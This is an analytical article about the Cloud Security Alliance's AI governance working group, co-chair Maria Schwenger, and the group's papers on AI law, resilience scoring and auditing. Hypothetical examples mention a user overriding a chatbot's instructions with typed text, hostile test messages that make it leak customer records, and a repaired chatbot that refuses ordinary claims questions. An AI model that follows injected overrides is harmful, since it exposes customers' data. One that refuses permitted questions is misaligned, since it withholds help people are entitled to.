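# Maria Schwenger and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Governance and Compliance Working Group

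## How the working group began, what it was for and who led it

The AI Governance and Compliance Working Group was a group of volunteers who wrote guidance for organisations on how to oversee their use of artificial intelligence and keep it within the law. It belonged to the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body that publishes security guidance and runs certification programmes. The group began holding calls in November 2023 as one of four groups in the CSA's AI Safety Initiative. In April 2025 the CSA listed three co-chairs, including Maria Schwenger, a security executive who also goes by MJ. The CSA has since reorganised its AI work.

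### The launch of the AI Safety Initiative

Jim Reavis launched the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) in 2009, when companies were starting to rent computing power and software over the internet instead of running their own machines. Companies that rent cannot easily inspect what their providers do, and much of the CSA's work addresses that problem. It writes best practices, trains and certifies professionals, and keeps a public registry of security assessments under its Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR) programme. The registry held more than 3,400 assessments of cloud providers, according to the CSA's *AI Safety Initiative* page of early June 2026.

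Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, reached many companies as a service on somebody else's computers. Reavis said in Duo's news report on the launch, *New Initiative Seeks to Bring Collaboration to AI Security*, that the CSA had wanted to work on AI for several years and that the pairing of generative AI with cloud delivery prompted it to act. At the 2023 RSA Conference, a security industry gathering, the CSA released a draft paper, *Security Implications of ChatGPT*. On 20 July that year the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) named Caleb Sima, a co-founder of two security start-ups, as chair of the AI Safety Initiative, to develop its AI strategy.

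The public launch came almost five months later, on 12 December 2023, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) announced the initiative in partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Experts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) joined, and the agency's director, Jen Easterly, contributed a supportive statement. CISA was not a named partner, and the initiative's guidance was not government policy. In late November, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published their own joint guidelines for secure AI development, which Redmondmag's *AI Safety Initiative Formed by the Cloud Security Alliance* discussed alongside the launch and a US executive order on AI from late October.

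The partnership required little of the companies, at least publicly. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief security officer, spoke of lending expertise to help draft guidelines, but no company promised in the announcement to follow them. By early June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance listed people from all five companies, and Christine Lai of CISA, on the Executive Leadership Council that steers the initiative.

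The CSA also reported more than 1,500 "expert participants", the most for any initiative in its 14 years. That number covers all four working groups, and the CSA did not explain what a person had to do to be counted. Since anyone could join a group, even just to listen, the figure better indicates how many people were interested than how many did any work.

### Four groups and one chatbot

At least three of the four groups had calls scheduled before the launch. The Cloud Security Alliance's April 2024 *AI Safety Initiative* page dates the first Technology and Risk call to 30 October 2023 and the governance group's "kick-off" to 16 November. The Organizational Responsibilities group followed on 20 November.

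Each group had its own task. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Technology and Risk*, the Technology and Risk group was to follow advances in AI and to identify and forecast the threats and vulnerabilities that came with them. The Controls group was to build a framework of safeguards in line with the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and Reavis hoped to have a controls framework complete within a year. The Organizational Responsibilities group had a narrower remit than its name suggests. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* describes its task as defining roles within security teams and working out how the duties and knowledge of, for example, a product security team change when AI is introduced. The Governance and Compliance group covered standards, policy and law.

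Suppose an insurer wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about claims. The governance group would cover the insurer's legal duties, including which privacy rules apply to the conversations, whether customers must know they are talking to a machine, and who in the company is responsible for a wrong reply. Technology and Risk would look at how the chatbot could fail or be attacked, for example by a user typing text that overrides the insurer's instructions. The Controls group would list the safeguards, such as limits on the customer records the chatbot can access, in a form an auditor can check. Organizational Responsibilities would decide which security staff test the chatbot and monitor it afterwards, and what they need to learn first.

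In practice, the groups' subjects overlapped. A log of the chatbot's conversations, for example, is a legal matter and a safeguard, and someone has to be responsible for it. The CSA did not always keep the groups apart either. On its page for the *AI Controls Framework Working Group Charter 2024* (2024), it described the Controls group in the words it used elsewhere for Technology and Risk, though this may only be a copying error. It also filed its May 2024 paper on AI law, *Principles to Practice* (2024), under the initiative as a whole, although law was the governance group's subject.

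### A large mandate and small means

In *AI Resilience*, one of the group's own papers, Spleiss (2024) distinguished governance from compliance. Governance works from the top down, with senior managers deciding on strategy, how much risk to accept and the resulting policies. Compliance works from the bottom up, as employees carry out those policies and keep the organisation within laws, industry standards and its own code of conduct.

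According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance & Compliance* page, as it stood in April 2025, the group "aspires to be the industry's cornerstone" for AI governance and compliance standards. Besides helping companies, it aimed to shape policy, influence legislation and create benchmarks.

The volunteer group could write standards and propose benchmarks on its own, but it could not require anyone to use them, including the companies that backed the initiative. It had even less control over whether legislatures paid attention to its work.

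The working group's members were volunteers, and the CSA required no experience of them. They could help write a publication from start to finish or spend 15 minutes reviewing one that was nearly done. The group's hour-long calls were scheduled every two weeks on Thursday mornings, Pacific time. The calendar shows 52 calls between 16 November 2023 and 30 October 2025, including two in the days after Christmas, so members had at most 52 hours of scheduled discussion in two years. Most of the writing probably happened outside the calls, as it did in the sister group, where calls were for coordination and "writing is primarily done between calls", according to the CSA's *AI Technology and Risk* page. The governance group's page listed one CSA employee, the research analyst Ryan Gifford, as its staff lead.

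Even with no law behind it, a CSA text can put some pressure on companies if customers start to demand that their suppliers meet it. The STAR registry offers a way to do this, and the CSA has extended it to AI. The extension draws on tools such as the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards. The governance group's work was less suited to this approach than the Controls group's, because a company can show that it has a safeguard in place far more easily than it can show that it has absorbed a policy paper.

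The initiative also took a position on how much law there should be. In April 2024 the Cloud Security Alliance said one of its aims was to complement governments' AI assurance programmes with "a healthy degree of industry self-regulation". Reavis told Duo that governments would regulate AI more heavily than they had cloud computing, and that companies were more welcoming of regulation this time. The governance group's mandate can be read as an attempt to have industry practice written down by the time the rules arrived. This carries a risk, since companies that sell AI models sit on the initiative's leadership council and some of them might prefer lighter rules. *CSA Research* describes the organisation's work as "vendor-neutral and consensus driven". Outsiders who take part in open review can test that claim before a paper is published.

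### The co-chairs

In April 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance listed Schwenger, Dan Stocker and Chantal Spleiss as the governance group's three co-chairs, the volunteers who share its leadership. It did not give their appointment dates, so it is unclear which of them, if any, led the group from its first call.

Spleiss consults for pharmaceutical and medical technology companies on compliance and cybersecurity, and is the lead author of *AI Resilience*. Tech Show Frankfurt's *2025 Speakers*, which listed her talks on 4 and 5 June 2025, still described her as co-chair. The CSA's page carried no biography of Stocker, and RecordPoint's *Enabling AI adoption*, an undated notice for a webinar on keeping sensitive data from leaking through AI systems, identifies him only by his CSA role.

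Schwenger has a fuller entry, the Cloud Security Alliance's *MJ Schwenger* profile, which gives her title as "vCIO/CISO, RCP". vCIO usually stands for virtual chief information officer, an executive who serves a company from outside, and CISO for chief information security officer. RCP is presumably her firm. The profile credits her with expertise in cybersecurity, privacy and compliance, AI, cloud modernisation and software development. It is promotional, and it claims higher returns and productivity without giving figures or naming employers.

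Brian Dawson interviewed Schwenger about DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into the rapid, continuous release of software, for the podcast DevOps Radio. In his pandemic-era article *Is Artificial Intelligence the Future of DevSecOps?*, he reported that she had helped build programming interfaces for IBM's Watson AI service and was by then head of application security and data protection at American Family Insurance. She argued that older methods, in which teams worked through a project in one long sequence, gave security staff time to examine it. Now each short round of development needs its own security cycle, she said, while cloud tools and programming interfaces give attackers more places to try. She expected AI to speed up defenders' work. She and her colleagues had run an experiment on whether AI could supply new measures and tasks for DevSecOps, but she kept the results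 for a conference talk later that month.

She was also the sole speaker in CloudBees' *When DevOps and ZeroTrust Join Forces*, a half-hour session on "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside the network. According to the session's description, fast release cycles make zero trust harder to set up, but it can simplify security without slowing developers down.

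ArmorCode's *Expert Experiences* (2024), a podcast episode of 31 January 2024, is closest in time to the governance group's start, coming eleven weeks after the first scheduled call. Schwenger discussed generative AI as both a tool and a threat for security teams. She expected it to disrupt secure design, the detection and automatic repair of software flaws, the shortage of security skills, and regulation by governments and within businesses. Except for regulation, these topics concern the daily work of a security department. This suggests that she came to AI governance from software security rather than from law or public policy, and her solo appearances reveal little about what she thinks AI law should require.

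### How a paper is made, and who answers for it

For her views on governance one has to turn to co-authored CSA papers, and there the credits matter. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research Lifecycle* (2026) sets out six stages:

1. **Proposal** (one to four months). Anyone may submit an idea. CSA staff vet it, and the working group chooses by consensus.
2. **Approval** (one to four months). Members draw up a charter or project plan, and CSA advisory groups accept it or not.
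3. **Execution** (four to twelve months). The CSA calls for contributors, and the volunteers divide up the work and write a draft.
4. **Peer review** (one to three months). The draft goes to the working group, then to CSA advisory councils, then to the public.
5. **Publication** (one month). Editors and designers prepare the text, and the CSA's research staff give final approval.
6. **Dissemination** (no fixed end). The CSA promotes the paper and may later revise it.

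The first five stages take between eight months and two years in total. *Principles to Practice* came out on 5 May 2024, less than six months after the governance group's first scheduled call, so either the stages overlapped or the CSA moved faster early in the initiative. The 2026 document may also describe a more orderly process than the one volunteers followed in 2023, although the CSA's 2025 descriptions in *Research Lifecycle Approval Step* and *Research Lifecycle Peer Review Step* match it closely. The CSA's staff make the final decision, so a published paper is a CSA document that no single volunteer controls.

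The lead author is mainly responsible for the wording. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research Lead Author 2024* (2024) badge, a digital credential for volunteers, defines the lead author as the person who drafts the paper, combines group members' input and makes sure the content is accurate, working closely with the co-chairs and contributors. Contributors supply material for the draft, but the credits do not show how much. A reviewer has commented on a draft, possibly for just 15 minutes, and need not agree with the final text. Each credit applies to a particular paper and is not a rank. For example, Alex Sharpe received the lead author badge in November 2024 and is credited as a contributor to *AI Resilience*.

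"Co-chair", by contrast, is an office in the group and does not imply a part in writing any given paper. A co-chair may influence which projects go ahead and how the work proceeds, but has no personal veto over the text under the lifecycle. For example, *AI Resilience* credits one lead author, Spleiss, along with nine contributors, 32 reviewers and two CSA employees, but does not list Schwenger or Stocker.

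## The May 2024 paper on AI law and responsible use

*Principles to Practice: Responsible AI in a Dynamic Regulatory Environment*, the governance group's survey of AI law, had two lead authors, Maria Schwenger and Louis Pinault. Three contributors and 21 reviewers also worked on it. The Cloud Security Alliance credits the paper to the group on its download page. The Cloud Security Alliance (2024) announced the paper at the RSA Conference on 6 May 2024, a day after the paper's release date, together with *AI Resilience* and a paper on the duties of security teams.

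The 55-page paper is meant for executives, compliance managers and security professionals. It opens with a warning that it is not legal advice. The credits do not show who wrote which passage, so its views and mistakes can only be attributed to the authors as a group.

### The argument that law lags behind

The paper argues that the law cannot keep up with generative AI, and that privacy laws provide a foundation but offer little guidance on the particular problems of building and using AI. Companies adopt the technology anyway because they see a competitive advantage in it, and attackers have started using it too. The paper calls for technology companies to commit to responsible AI, policymakers to write clear guidelines and legislatures to pass effective regulations, all without stifling innovation.

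A table near the start divides rules from around the world into those the paper covers and those it leaves for later. The first column lists US executive orders and bills in Congress, the European Union's policy papers, AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the California Consumer Privacy Act as amended in 2020. The second lists national policies in China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, along with international work such as the OECD's recommendations on AI. The paper is therefore a guide to American and European law, although it marks China's rules as already enacted. It also has a chapter on HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which is in neither column, and describes ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, which the table leaves for later.

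Some of the paper's own cases suggest that older laws reach further than its thesis implies. One is a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission against iTutorGroup, which allegedly turned away more than 200 qualified applicants over 55. One applicant said the company rejected her immediately when she gave her real date of birth, then offered her an interview the next day when she gave a later one. The commission didn't need an AI law to bring the case. The paper's argument that bias is hard to prove inside an opaque system is more convincing, since few rejected applicants will think to reapply with a different date of birth.

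### Erasing one person from a trained model

The hardest problem in the paper is what a company should do when someone asks it to erase personal data already used to train a model. The GDPR gives people the right to demand erasure under certain conditions. California law lets residents ask a business to delete the personal information it has collected about them, but it covers only for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as more than $25 million in revenue.

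Suppose a woman posted her name, phone number and illness on a public forum, and a developer copied the page, along with millions of others, to train a language model. If she asks the developer to erase her data, it first has to find her in the dataset. This can be difficult, according to the paper, especially if the records have already been aggregated or anonymised. If the developer finds the page and deletes it, models trained on that dataset in future will not learn from it.

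Deleting the woman's post from the dataset does not change the existing model. During training, software repeatedly adjusted the model's numerical weights, or parameters, so that it predicted text better, and the post slightly influenced many of those adjustments. The right prompt might therefore still produce the woman's phone number. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, later described the problem in similar terms in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). According to the EDPB, models usually contain no separate records that anyone could isolate, but personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and someone may be able to extract it.

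The paper's chapter on California describes three remedies. The developer could remove the data and retrain the model on what is left, anonymise or redact particular data points, or try to remove the learned knowledge itself. According to the paper, there is no way to find one person's contribution in a large network, so the third remedy would in practice mean retraining from scratch, which is "economically not feasible nor environmentally friendly". Retraining with one record missing takes about as much computing power as the first full run, and another request could arrive the next day. The paper gives no cost figures. It also refers to networks with "hundreds of billions of layers", which must be a mistake for parameters, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

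The paper does not discuss a cheaper compromise, in which the developer collects erasure requests and leaves those people's data out of the next model it already plans to train. That would protect them in later models, but the old model would keep what it had learned from their data for as long as anyone used it.

The paper barely covers how the law handles cases where erasure is impractical. The EDPB explained much of this for Europe seven months later. It first considers whether the model still contains personal data. If the chance of extracting anyone's data is insignificant, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use, the model counts as anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to running it. The developer has to show this with evidence such as tests against known attacks.

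If the model is not anonymous and the developer trained it unlawfully, a national regulator can impose a fine or order the developer to erase all or part of the dataset, or even the model. The measure must be proportionate, and the regulator may consider technical and financial feasibility and whether the developer can correct the problem by retraining. High cost can therefore count against a drastic order, but it does not exempt the developer. The EDPB also suggested measures to avoid the problem, such as waiting between collecting data and using it so that people can object, or filtering personal data out of a model's answers. A filter could stop the woman's number from appearing but leave it in the weights.

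The May 2024 paper's technical argument has held up. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) reports that the EDPB concedes in its latest draft guidelines that developers still cannot easily make a model unlearn something. The paper's complaint that there was no established guidance on unlearning requests is now out of date in Europe.

### Hallucinations, liability and insurance

The paper defines hallucinations as realistic outputs that are inaccurate or made up. It warns that these could expose private information, help fraudsters and make privacy law harder to enforce. Its proposed remedies are sensible but ordinary: checking answers against several trusted sources, having people judge them, writing clear prompts and training on well-chosen data.

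This chapter does not distinguish between a chatbot revealing a customer's real address and inventing a criminal record for that customer. Both can fall under privacy law, since the EDPB also counts inaccurate information that a model infers about a person as personal data. But a company needs different defences against each, because checking an address for accuracy will not prevent a chatbot from leaking it.

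The paper discusses who is responsible when generative AI causes harm. It lists discrimination, privacy breaches, physical accidents and misinformation as the main risks, and product liability, negligence and privacy law as areas of law that may apply in some places. It calls for new legal frameworks and advises readers to consult a lawyer. One of its examples is an Air Canada chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. A Canadian tribunal had already ordered the airline to pay, so existing law was enough to settle who was responsible, at least in that case. The paper does not work through a harder case involving several companies, such as a hospital that uses one firm's software built on another firm's model.

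The paper devotes almost a page to "hallucination insurance", which would cover businesses for the cost of false or biased AI outputs. Such a policy might pay for legal fees, lost business, the repair of a security breach and perhaps regulators' fines. The paper describes the idea as novel and no substitute for careful development and human oversight. It links to a LinkedIn article on the subject but names no insurer, policy or price, so the passage is better read as a forecast than as advice on something a company could buy in 2024.

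### The safeguards and the image generator

A second table lists technical safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from data preparation to daily use. Before training, developers can anonymise data or replace names with codes, filter out what they do not need, and add synthetic examples to make the dataset more varied. During training, they can use federated learning, which leaves data on separate devices or servers, or differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no individual's record has much influence on the result. Later rows cover regular audits, human review of outputs and techniques for explaining a model's decisions.

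The list is still relevant. The EDPB names several of the same measures, including filtering, pseudonymisation and differential privacy, among those a regulator should look at when a company claims that its model is anonymous. However, the paper introduces the table as a set of techniques for complying with common data regulations but does not match any technique to a legal duty. A compliance manager could learn what differential privacy is but not which obligation it would help to meet.

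The case study that follows puts some of these measures together. A company builds a model that generates images and takes four main steps:

- It publishes a model card, a short document on the model's training data, intended uses and limits. The data combines customers' data, public datasets and synthetic material, and the company has documented where it came from and obtained "proper consent".
- It provides explanations alongside the images, showing which factors influenced each result, so that users can spot bias and developers can find faults.
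- It sends some outputs to human reviewers, for example when a result is unexpected or the model's confidence falls below a set level. Business staff, technical owners and data scientists review them together, and every testing cycle includes a check for bias.
- It audits the outputs regularly for stereotypes or for favouring certain groups, and retrains or adjusts the model if it finds them.

The paper's company example is best read as an illustration. It does not name the company, date the work or report any results, and it switches between a description of what the company did and instructions for readers. The paper does not state outright that the example is invented, but nothing in it is evidence that the steps work.

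The paper's only worked example also avoids the difficult parts. The company in it has consent for its data, although some of that data is public and getting consent from everyone in a large public dataset would be very hard. The example also omits the paper's hardest problem, because nobody asks the company to erase anything.

The EU has since strengthened the legal basis for the bias audits. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR gives special protection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, extends an existing permission to use such data to find and correct bias, so that it also covers systems outside the high-risk class. Companies may use the data only when it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

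### Where the paper gets European law wrong

The paper says that the GDPR requires "explicit user consent" for personal data used to train generative AI. That is wrong, and it contradicts the paper's own summary a page earlier, which lists legitimate interest as another lawful basis. As the European Data Protection Board explains, the GDPR does not rank its legal bases. A developer can rely on legitimate interest if the interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, the data is necessary to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. People can still object to this use of their data.

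According to *Caught in the web*, the law firm Slaughter and May's reading of the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines, legitimate interest is the most likely legal basis for data copied from websites, and consent is effectively ruled out. A company that followed the May 2024 paper might have dropped a lawful project or spent money seeking consent it did not need.

The chapter on the AI Act has more mistakes. It describes Article 9 as sorting AI systems into high, limited and minimal risk. Article 9 tells providers of high-risk systems how to manage risk, as the paper correctly states two pages later. Article 6 and two annexes determine which systems are high-risk, as the European Union's amending regulation confirms. The difference matters to anyone using the paper to look up the law, because a company has to know whether its system is high-risk before it can tell whether Article 9 applies.

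The paper also gives large language models as an example of high-risk systems. Under the Act's preamble, which the EDPB quotes, a model is a component and becomes part of an AI system only when a developer adds something such as a user interface. Whether the system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. A language model inside a tool that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while the same model in an app that suggests recipes normally would not be.

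Articles 53 and 55 set separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, but the paper describes them as rules for high-risk systems such as biometric identification. It also gives providers of general-purpose models 36 months to comply, without mentioning that this period was only for models already on the market when the duties began. A company relying on this when launching a new model could have missed its deadline by two years. The rest of the chapter is more reliable, including the maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices.

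### What became of the rules

The paper's US material became outdated fastest. The paper called President Biden's executive order of October 2023 "a landmark effort", but acknowledged that the order did not itself redefine the law. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than nine months after the paper came out.

California, by contrast, approved final rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. One chapter of the paper accurately described the November 2023 draft, which included advance notices to consumers, a right to opt out, a right to an explanation and risk assessments. Another chapter listed a "California Automated Decision Making Act" as if it were a statute, with a link to the state privacy agency's announcement of the same draft. The final rules are narrower than the draft and apply to technology that replaces, or substantially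 replaces, human judgement in significant decisions such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Businesses that already use such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for them.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three months after the paper. Its main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later, but an amending regulation delayed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for listed uses of AI now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law on 2 August 2028. Generative AI systems already on the market before August 2026 got a four-month extension, to 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as artificial. The amendments also ban AI systems for making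 child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, neither of which is in the paper's list of prohibited practices.

The GDPR remains in force, and regulators are still working out how it applies to AI. The EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) in July and took comments until 30 October. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, but governments disagreed over its content and postponed a vote planned for 29 June, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, that it has been in talks with global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models.

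A company could still use the paper in late 2026 to work out what to ask about its data, outputs and contracts. It should not rely on the paper for what the AI Act requires or when, and it should check the paper's statements about consent against the EDPB's opinion.

The paper ends with three recommendations: faster AI legislation, international cooperation to make countries' rules more alike, and strong technical standards for responsible development. Later events support the third. The EU legislated quickly, then postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards that companies needed to follow them were late. The paper also predicted that proper legislation would "alleviate the burden on companies". In its amending regulation, the EU found that the burden had been heavier than expected, and blamed the late standards and the slow creation of national bodies to oversee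 the law. There has been less progress on cooperation, judging by the laws the paper covers. The US government dropped its order while California and the EU kept their own rules, so a company working in all three places still faces the patchwork that the paper criticised.

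## The group's papers on benchmarking and auditing AI, 2024 to 2025

While lawmakers were still writing and revising the rules, companies had to decide whether the AI systems they already used were good enough. The governance group addressed that problem in three papers, proposing a resilience score in May 2024, a way to audit AI systems in November 2024, and a method for fitting AI into a company's processes in June 2025.

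Schwenger's co-chair, Chantal Spleiss, is the person most closely tied to this work. Her Tech Show Frankfurt speaker biography mentions three CSA white papers, including ones on AI risk management and dynamic processes. Schwenger is not credited in the resilience paper or named on the CSA's page for the process paper, although that page's list may be incomplete. The CSA's page for the audit paper lists no authors, so her role in it, if any, is unclear. The resilience, process and audit papers are therefore not good evidence of Schwenger's views.

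### Nine failures and seven industries

Spleiss's *AI Resilience: A Revolutionary Benchmarking Model for AI Safety* starts with nine cases of AI going wrong between 2016 and 2024. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist remarks within a day of its launch, Amazon dropped a recruiting tool that favoured men, and a driver died in a crash after switching on Tesla's Autopilot. The other cases concern a healthcare algorithm, Apple's credit card, risk scores for offenders, Air Canada's chatbot, a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of AI to refuse care to elderly patients, and the images that Google's Gemini produced.

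The most instructive example is the healthcare algorithm, which predicted which patients needed extra care. Its developers had left race out of the data, but the algorithm used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Because costs partly reflected unequal access to care, it underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

Spleiss concludes that bias in generative AI has been the biggest concern, but the cases do not support this, because most of the biased systems listed rated or sorted people rather than generating content. Spleiss also gives conflicting accounts of the Apple card, first reporting that New York's financial regulator found no discrimination by sex, then later calling the card discriminatory and saying it violated the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk.

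The seven industries are cars, aviation, critical infrastructure, defence, education, finance and healthcare, and their problems differ. Airliners fly for decades, but AI changes so often that regulators have to keep updating their rules. Attackers could steer a power grid's AI by feeding false readings into the networked sensors it relies on. Hospitals may want to remove patients' race from their data to avoid bias, but doctors sometimes need it to treat someone safely. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed an update on only some of its servers, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes as its system kept buying the same shares.

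According to Spleiss, most regulations repeat the same general requirements, such as human oversight, testing and transparency, and offer hardly any new ideas for making AI safer. The paper's resilience score is intended as a new idea of this kind.

### A score with three parts

The argument for the score comes from evolution. A mutation may make an organism better at some task, but it lasts only if the organism also survives. Companies select AI mainly for performance, because performance earns money, so Spleiss wants regulators to make survival a criterion too. She also wants AI systems to differ from one another, as organisms do, presumably so that a single attack is less likely to work against all of them.

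This analogy is a reason to measure more than performance, but it does not provide a way to measure it. For that the paper turns to psychology, where one definition of resilience is the ability to resist stressors, bounce back from them and grow from them. The paper adapts this into three components:

- **Resistance** is the system's ability to keep up a required minimum performance when someone intrudes on, manipulates, misuses or abuses it.
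- **Resilience** is the time, capacity and capability it needs to return to that minimum after an incident.
- **Plasticity** is lasting change under stress, which can be damage or improvement. The paper treats it as a gauge of how much the system can take, so that people can act quickly on a failure or keep improving the system.

"Resilience" is the name of both the whole and one of its three components, which is confusing. Each component appears to get a score from 0 to 10, and the paper's only example result is 16:5-8-3, the sum followed by the three component scores.

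Take the insurer's claims chatbot again. The test results below are invented, and the points are those of the paper's example.

1. The insurer sets the minimum performance: correct answers to 95% of questions, and no disclosure of one customer's records to another.
2. For resistance, testers send the chatbot 1,000 hostile messages. It copes with most of them but reveals a customer's record in a few cases. The assessor gives it 5.
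3. For resilience, the assessor looks at the recovery. Staff take the chatbot offline, repair it and have it back at the minimum within two hours. It gets 8.
4. For plasticity, the testers return a month later. The repair blocks the old attack, but the chatbot now also refuses some ordinary questions about claims. It gets 3.
5. The assessor adds the points, 5 + 8 + 3 = 16, and writes 16:5-8-3.

The paper settles only how to add up the points. It has no scale for turning a test result into points, no threshold below which a system fails, and no results from any system. A second assessor could score one leaked record as a 0 for resistance, and the paper provides no way to tell which assessor is wrong. The right time scale for recovery also depends on the use. Two hours is quick for a chatbot, but Knight Capital lost $440 million in less than an hour.

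The total can also mislead, because if the points are whole numbers, 90 different combinations add up to 16. One of them is 0-8-8, which describes a system that gives way to every attack but recovers well. Printing the components beside the sum partly solves this problem, and Spleiss hopes it will help people who combine several AI systems. But the paper has no rule for combining scores. Suppose the insurer puts a filter with a resistance of 9 in front of the chatbot. The pair is harder to attack than the chatbot alone only if every message has to pass through the filter.

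Spleiss acknowledges some of these difficulties, noting that psychologists have trouble measuring resilience in people and that the criteria for judging AI are unclear. She calls for standardised metrics. She also objects that HELM, a Stanford benchmark that then had 87 scenarios and 50 metrics, focuses on performance and preventing harm, but HELM produces results that other people can check. The resilience score is still a proposal for a benchmark, although the paper's summary promises a "practical tool". Companies can follow the paper's simpler advice without a score, by giving users a manual, training and warnings and, where possible, blocking uses outside the system's purpose.

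Nobody appears to have published a resilience score for a real system or an independent test of the method, but the CSA and its branches promoted the idea. In the preface to the Chinese edition, Spleiss's *AI 韧性* (2024), Yale Li, the chair of the CSA's Greater China branch, recommended the score to companies as a new assessment tool. (That edition lists many of the English paper's reviewers as its main authors and Spleiss as CSA staff, so its credits are unreliable.) A Korean edition, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Resilience A Revolutionary Benchmarking Model for AI Safety* (2024), appeared the same month. A year after the model's release, Rempe, the CSA's community engagement manager, promoted it again in *When AI Breaks Bad* (2025).

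The CSA later helped to lead RiskRubric.ai, a scheme that actually rates AI models, but with different measures from those in the 2024 score. It covers hundreds of language models and rates their transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation, according to Digital IT News' *RiskRubric.ai Introduces AI Model Risk Leaderboard*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched an AI Resilience Center of Excellence in August 2026, but the name alone does not show that the centre uses the 2024 resilience score.

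### Auditing beyond the law

The CSA released *AI Risk Management: Thinking Beyond Regulatory Boundaries* on 13 November 2024. In its press release the next day, the Cloud Security Alliance (2024) credited the governance group with drafting it. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Report Plots Path to Trustworthy AI*, the paper starts from the fact that regulation lags behind AI, as does the group's paper on AI law. It concludes that an auditor who checks only for compliance can miss threats that regulators have not anticipated.

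The paper recommends that auditors challenge assumptions and look for unintended behaviour. They should also check whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions, whether it is biased, and whether it can withstand disruption, recover and adapt. These last three abilities closely resemble the three components of the resilience score.

The paper has two parts, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Risk Management* (2024) page. The first explains what an auditor needs to know about each part of an AI system, including its infrastructure, sensors, data storage, communication interfaces, control systems and privacy methods. The second is a set of appendices that list possible questions about each technology. The audit covers the system from development to decommissioning.

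The healthcare algorithm from the resilience paper shows why the whole life matters. An auditor working in this way might ask the following questions, which are illustrations and not quotations from the appendices:

- **Development:** What does the model actually predict, and is cost a fair measure of need?
- **Deployment:** Can a doctor see why a patient received a low score, and overrule it? What happens if the connection to the hospital's records fails?
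- **Monitoring:** Does the model miss more sick patients in one group than in another, and has that changed since launch?
- **Decommissioning:** Who deletes the patient data and the remaining copies of the model, and how will the hospital choose patients afterwards?

Asking the question about cost would probably have exposed the bias, but checking only for race among the model's inputs would have missed it.

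### Questions without pass marks

The case for auditing AI beyond what the law requires has grown stronger since 2024. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so a company that audited only against those rules would still have no binding requirements to test against in late 2026.

Laws in force also leave gaps. The law firm ZwillGen argues that the high-risk categories in the EU's and Colorado's AI laws show what regulators prioritise, not every risk a business faces. A system outside those categories can still make bad decisions, cause a security incident or lose customers' trust. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, and that businesses and civil society can fill some of the gaps. This supports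 voluntary action in general but does not show that the governance group's questions are the right ones.

Those questions are weak because they have no pass marks. The Cloud Security Alliance presents them as guidelines that should stimulate "unconventional thinking". Suppose two auditors ask whether the hospital's model treats Black and white patients fairly. One accepts a difference of five percentage points between the two groups in the share of sick patients the model misses, while the other rejects anything above one. Both have followed the paper, yet the hospital passes or fails depending on which auditor it hires, so it has a reason to hire the more lenient one. The CSA promises a way to assess AI "impartially", but that requires someone to set the criteria before seeing the results.

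A long list of questions may also fail to match a system's risk. For example, an auditor could spend days on the hospital's data storage and five minutes on what the model predicts. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* criticises the field in general for safety practices that are out of proportion to a system's risk, or even unrelated to it.

Fixed tests also miss problems, as the check for race shows. The hospital would do best to use open questions to find out what could go wrong, then write down a limit for each problem before testing the model. The November 2024 paper helps with the open questions, but it cannot by itself support a certificate or a fair comparison between two hospitals. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines*, which were open for comment until September 2025, come closer, with auditing steps for each of 243 controls,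 though these steps are "not exhaustive or prescriptive".

The trade press covered the audit paper's release (for example, Mitchell, 2024, *New guidelines released for AI auditing by Cloud Security Alliance*). No organisation appears to have published an audit based on the paper, and nobody seems to have tested whether different auditors using it reach the same conclusions.

### Fitting AI into a company's processes

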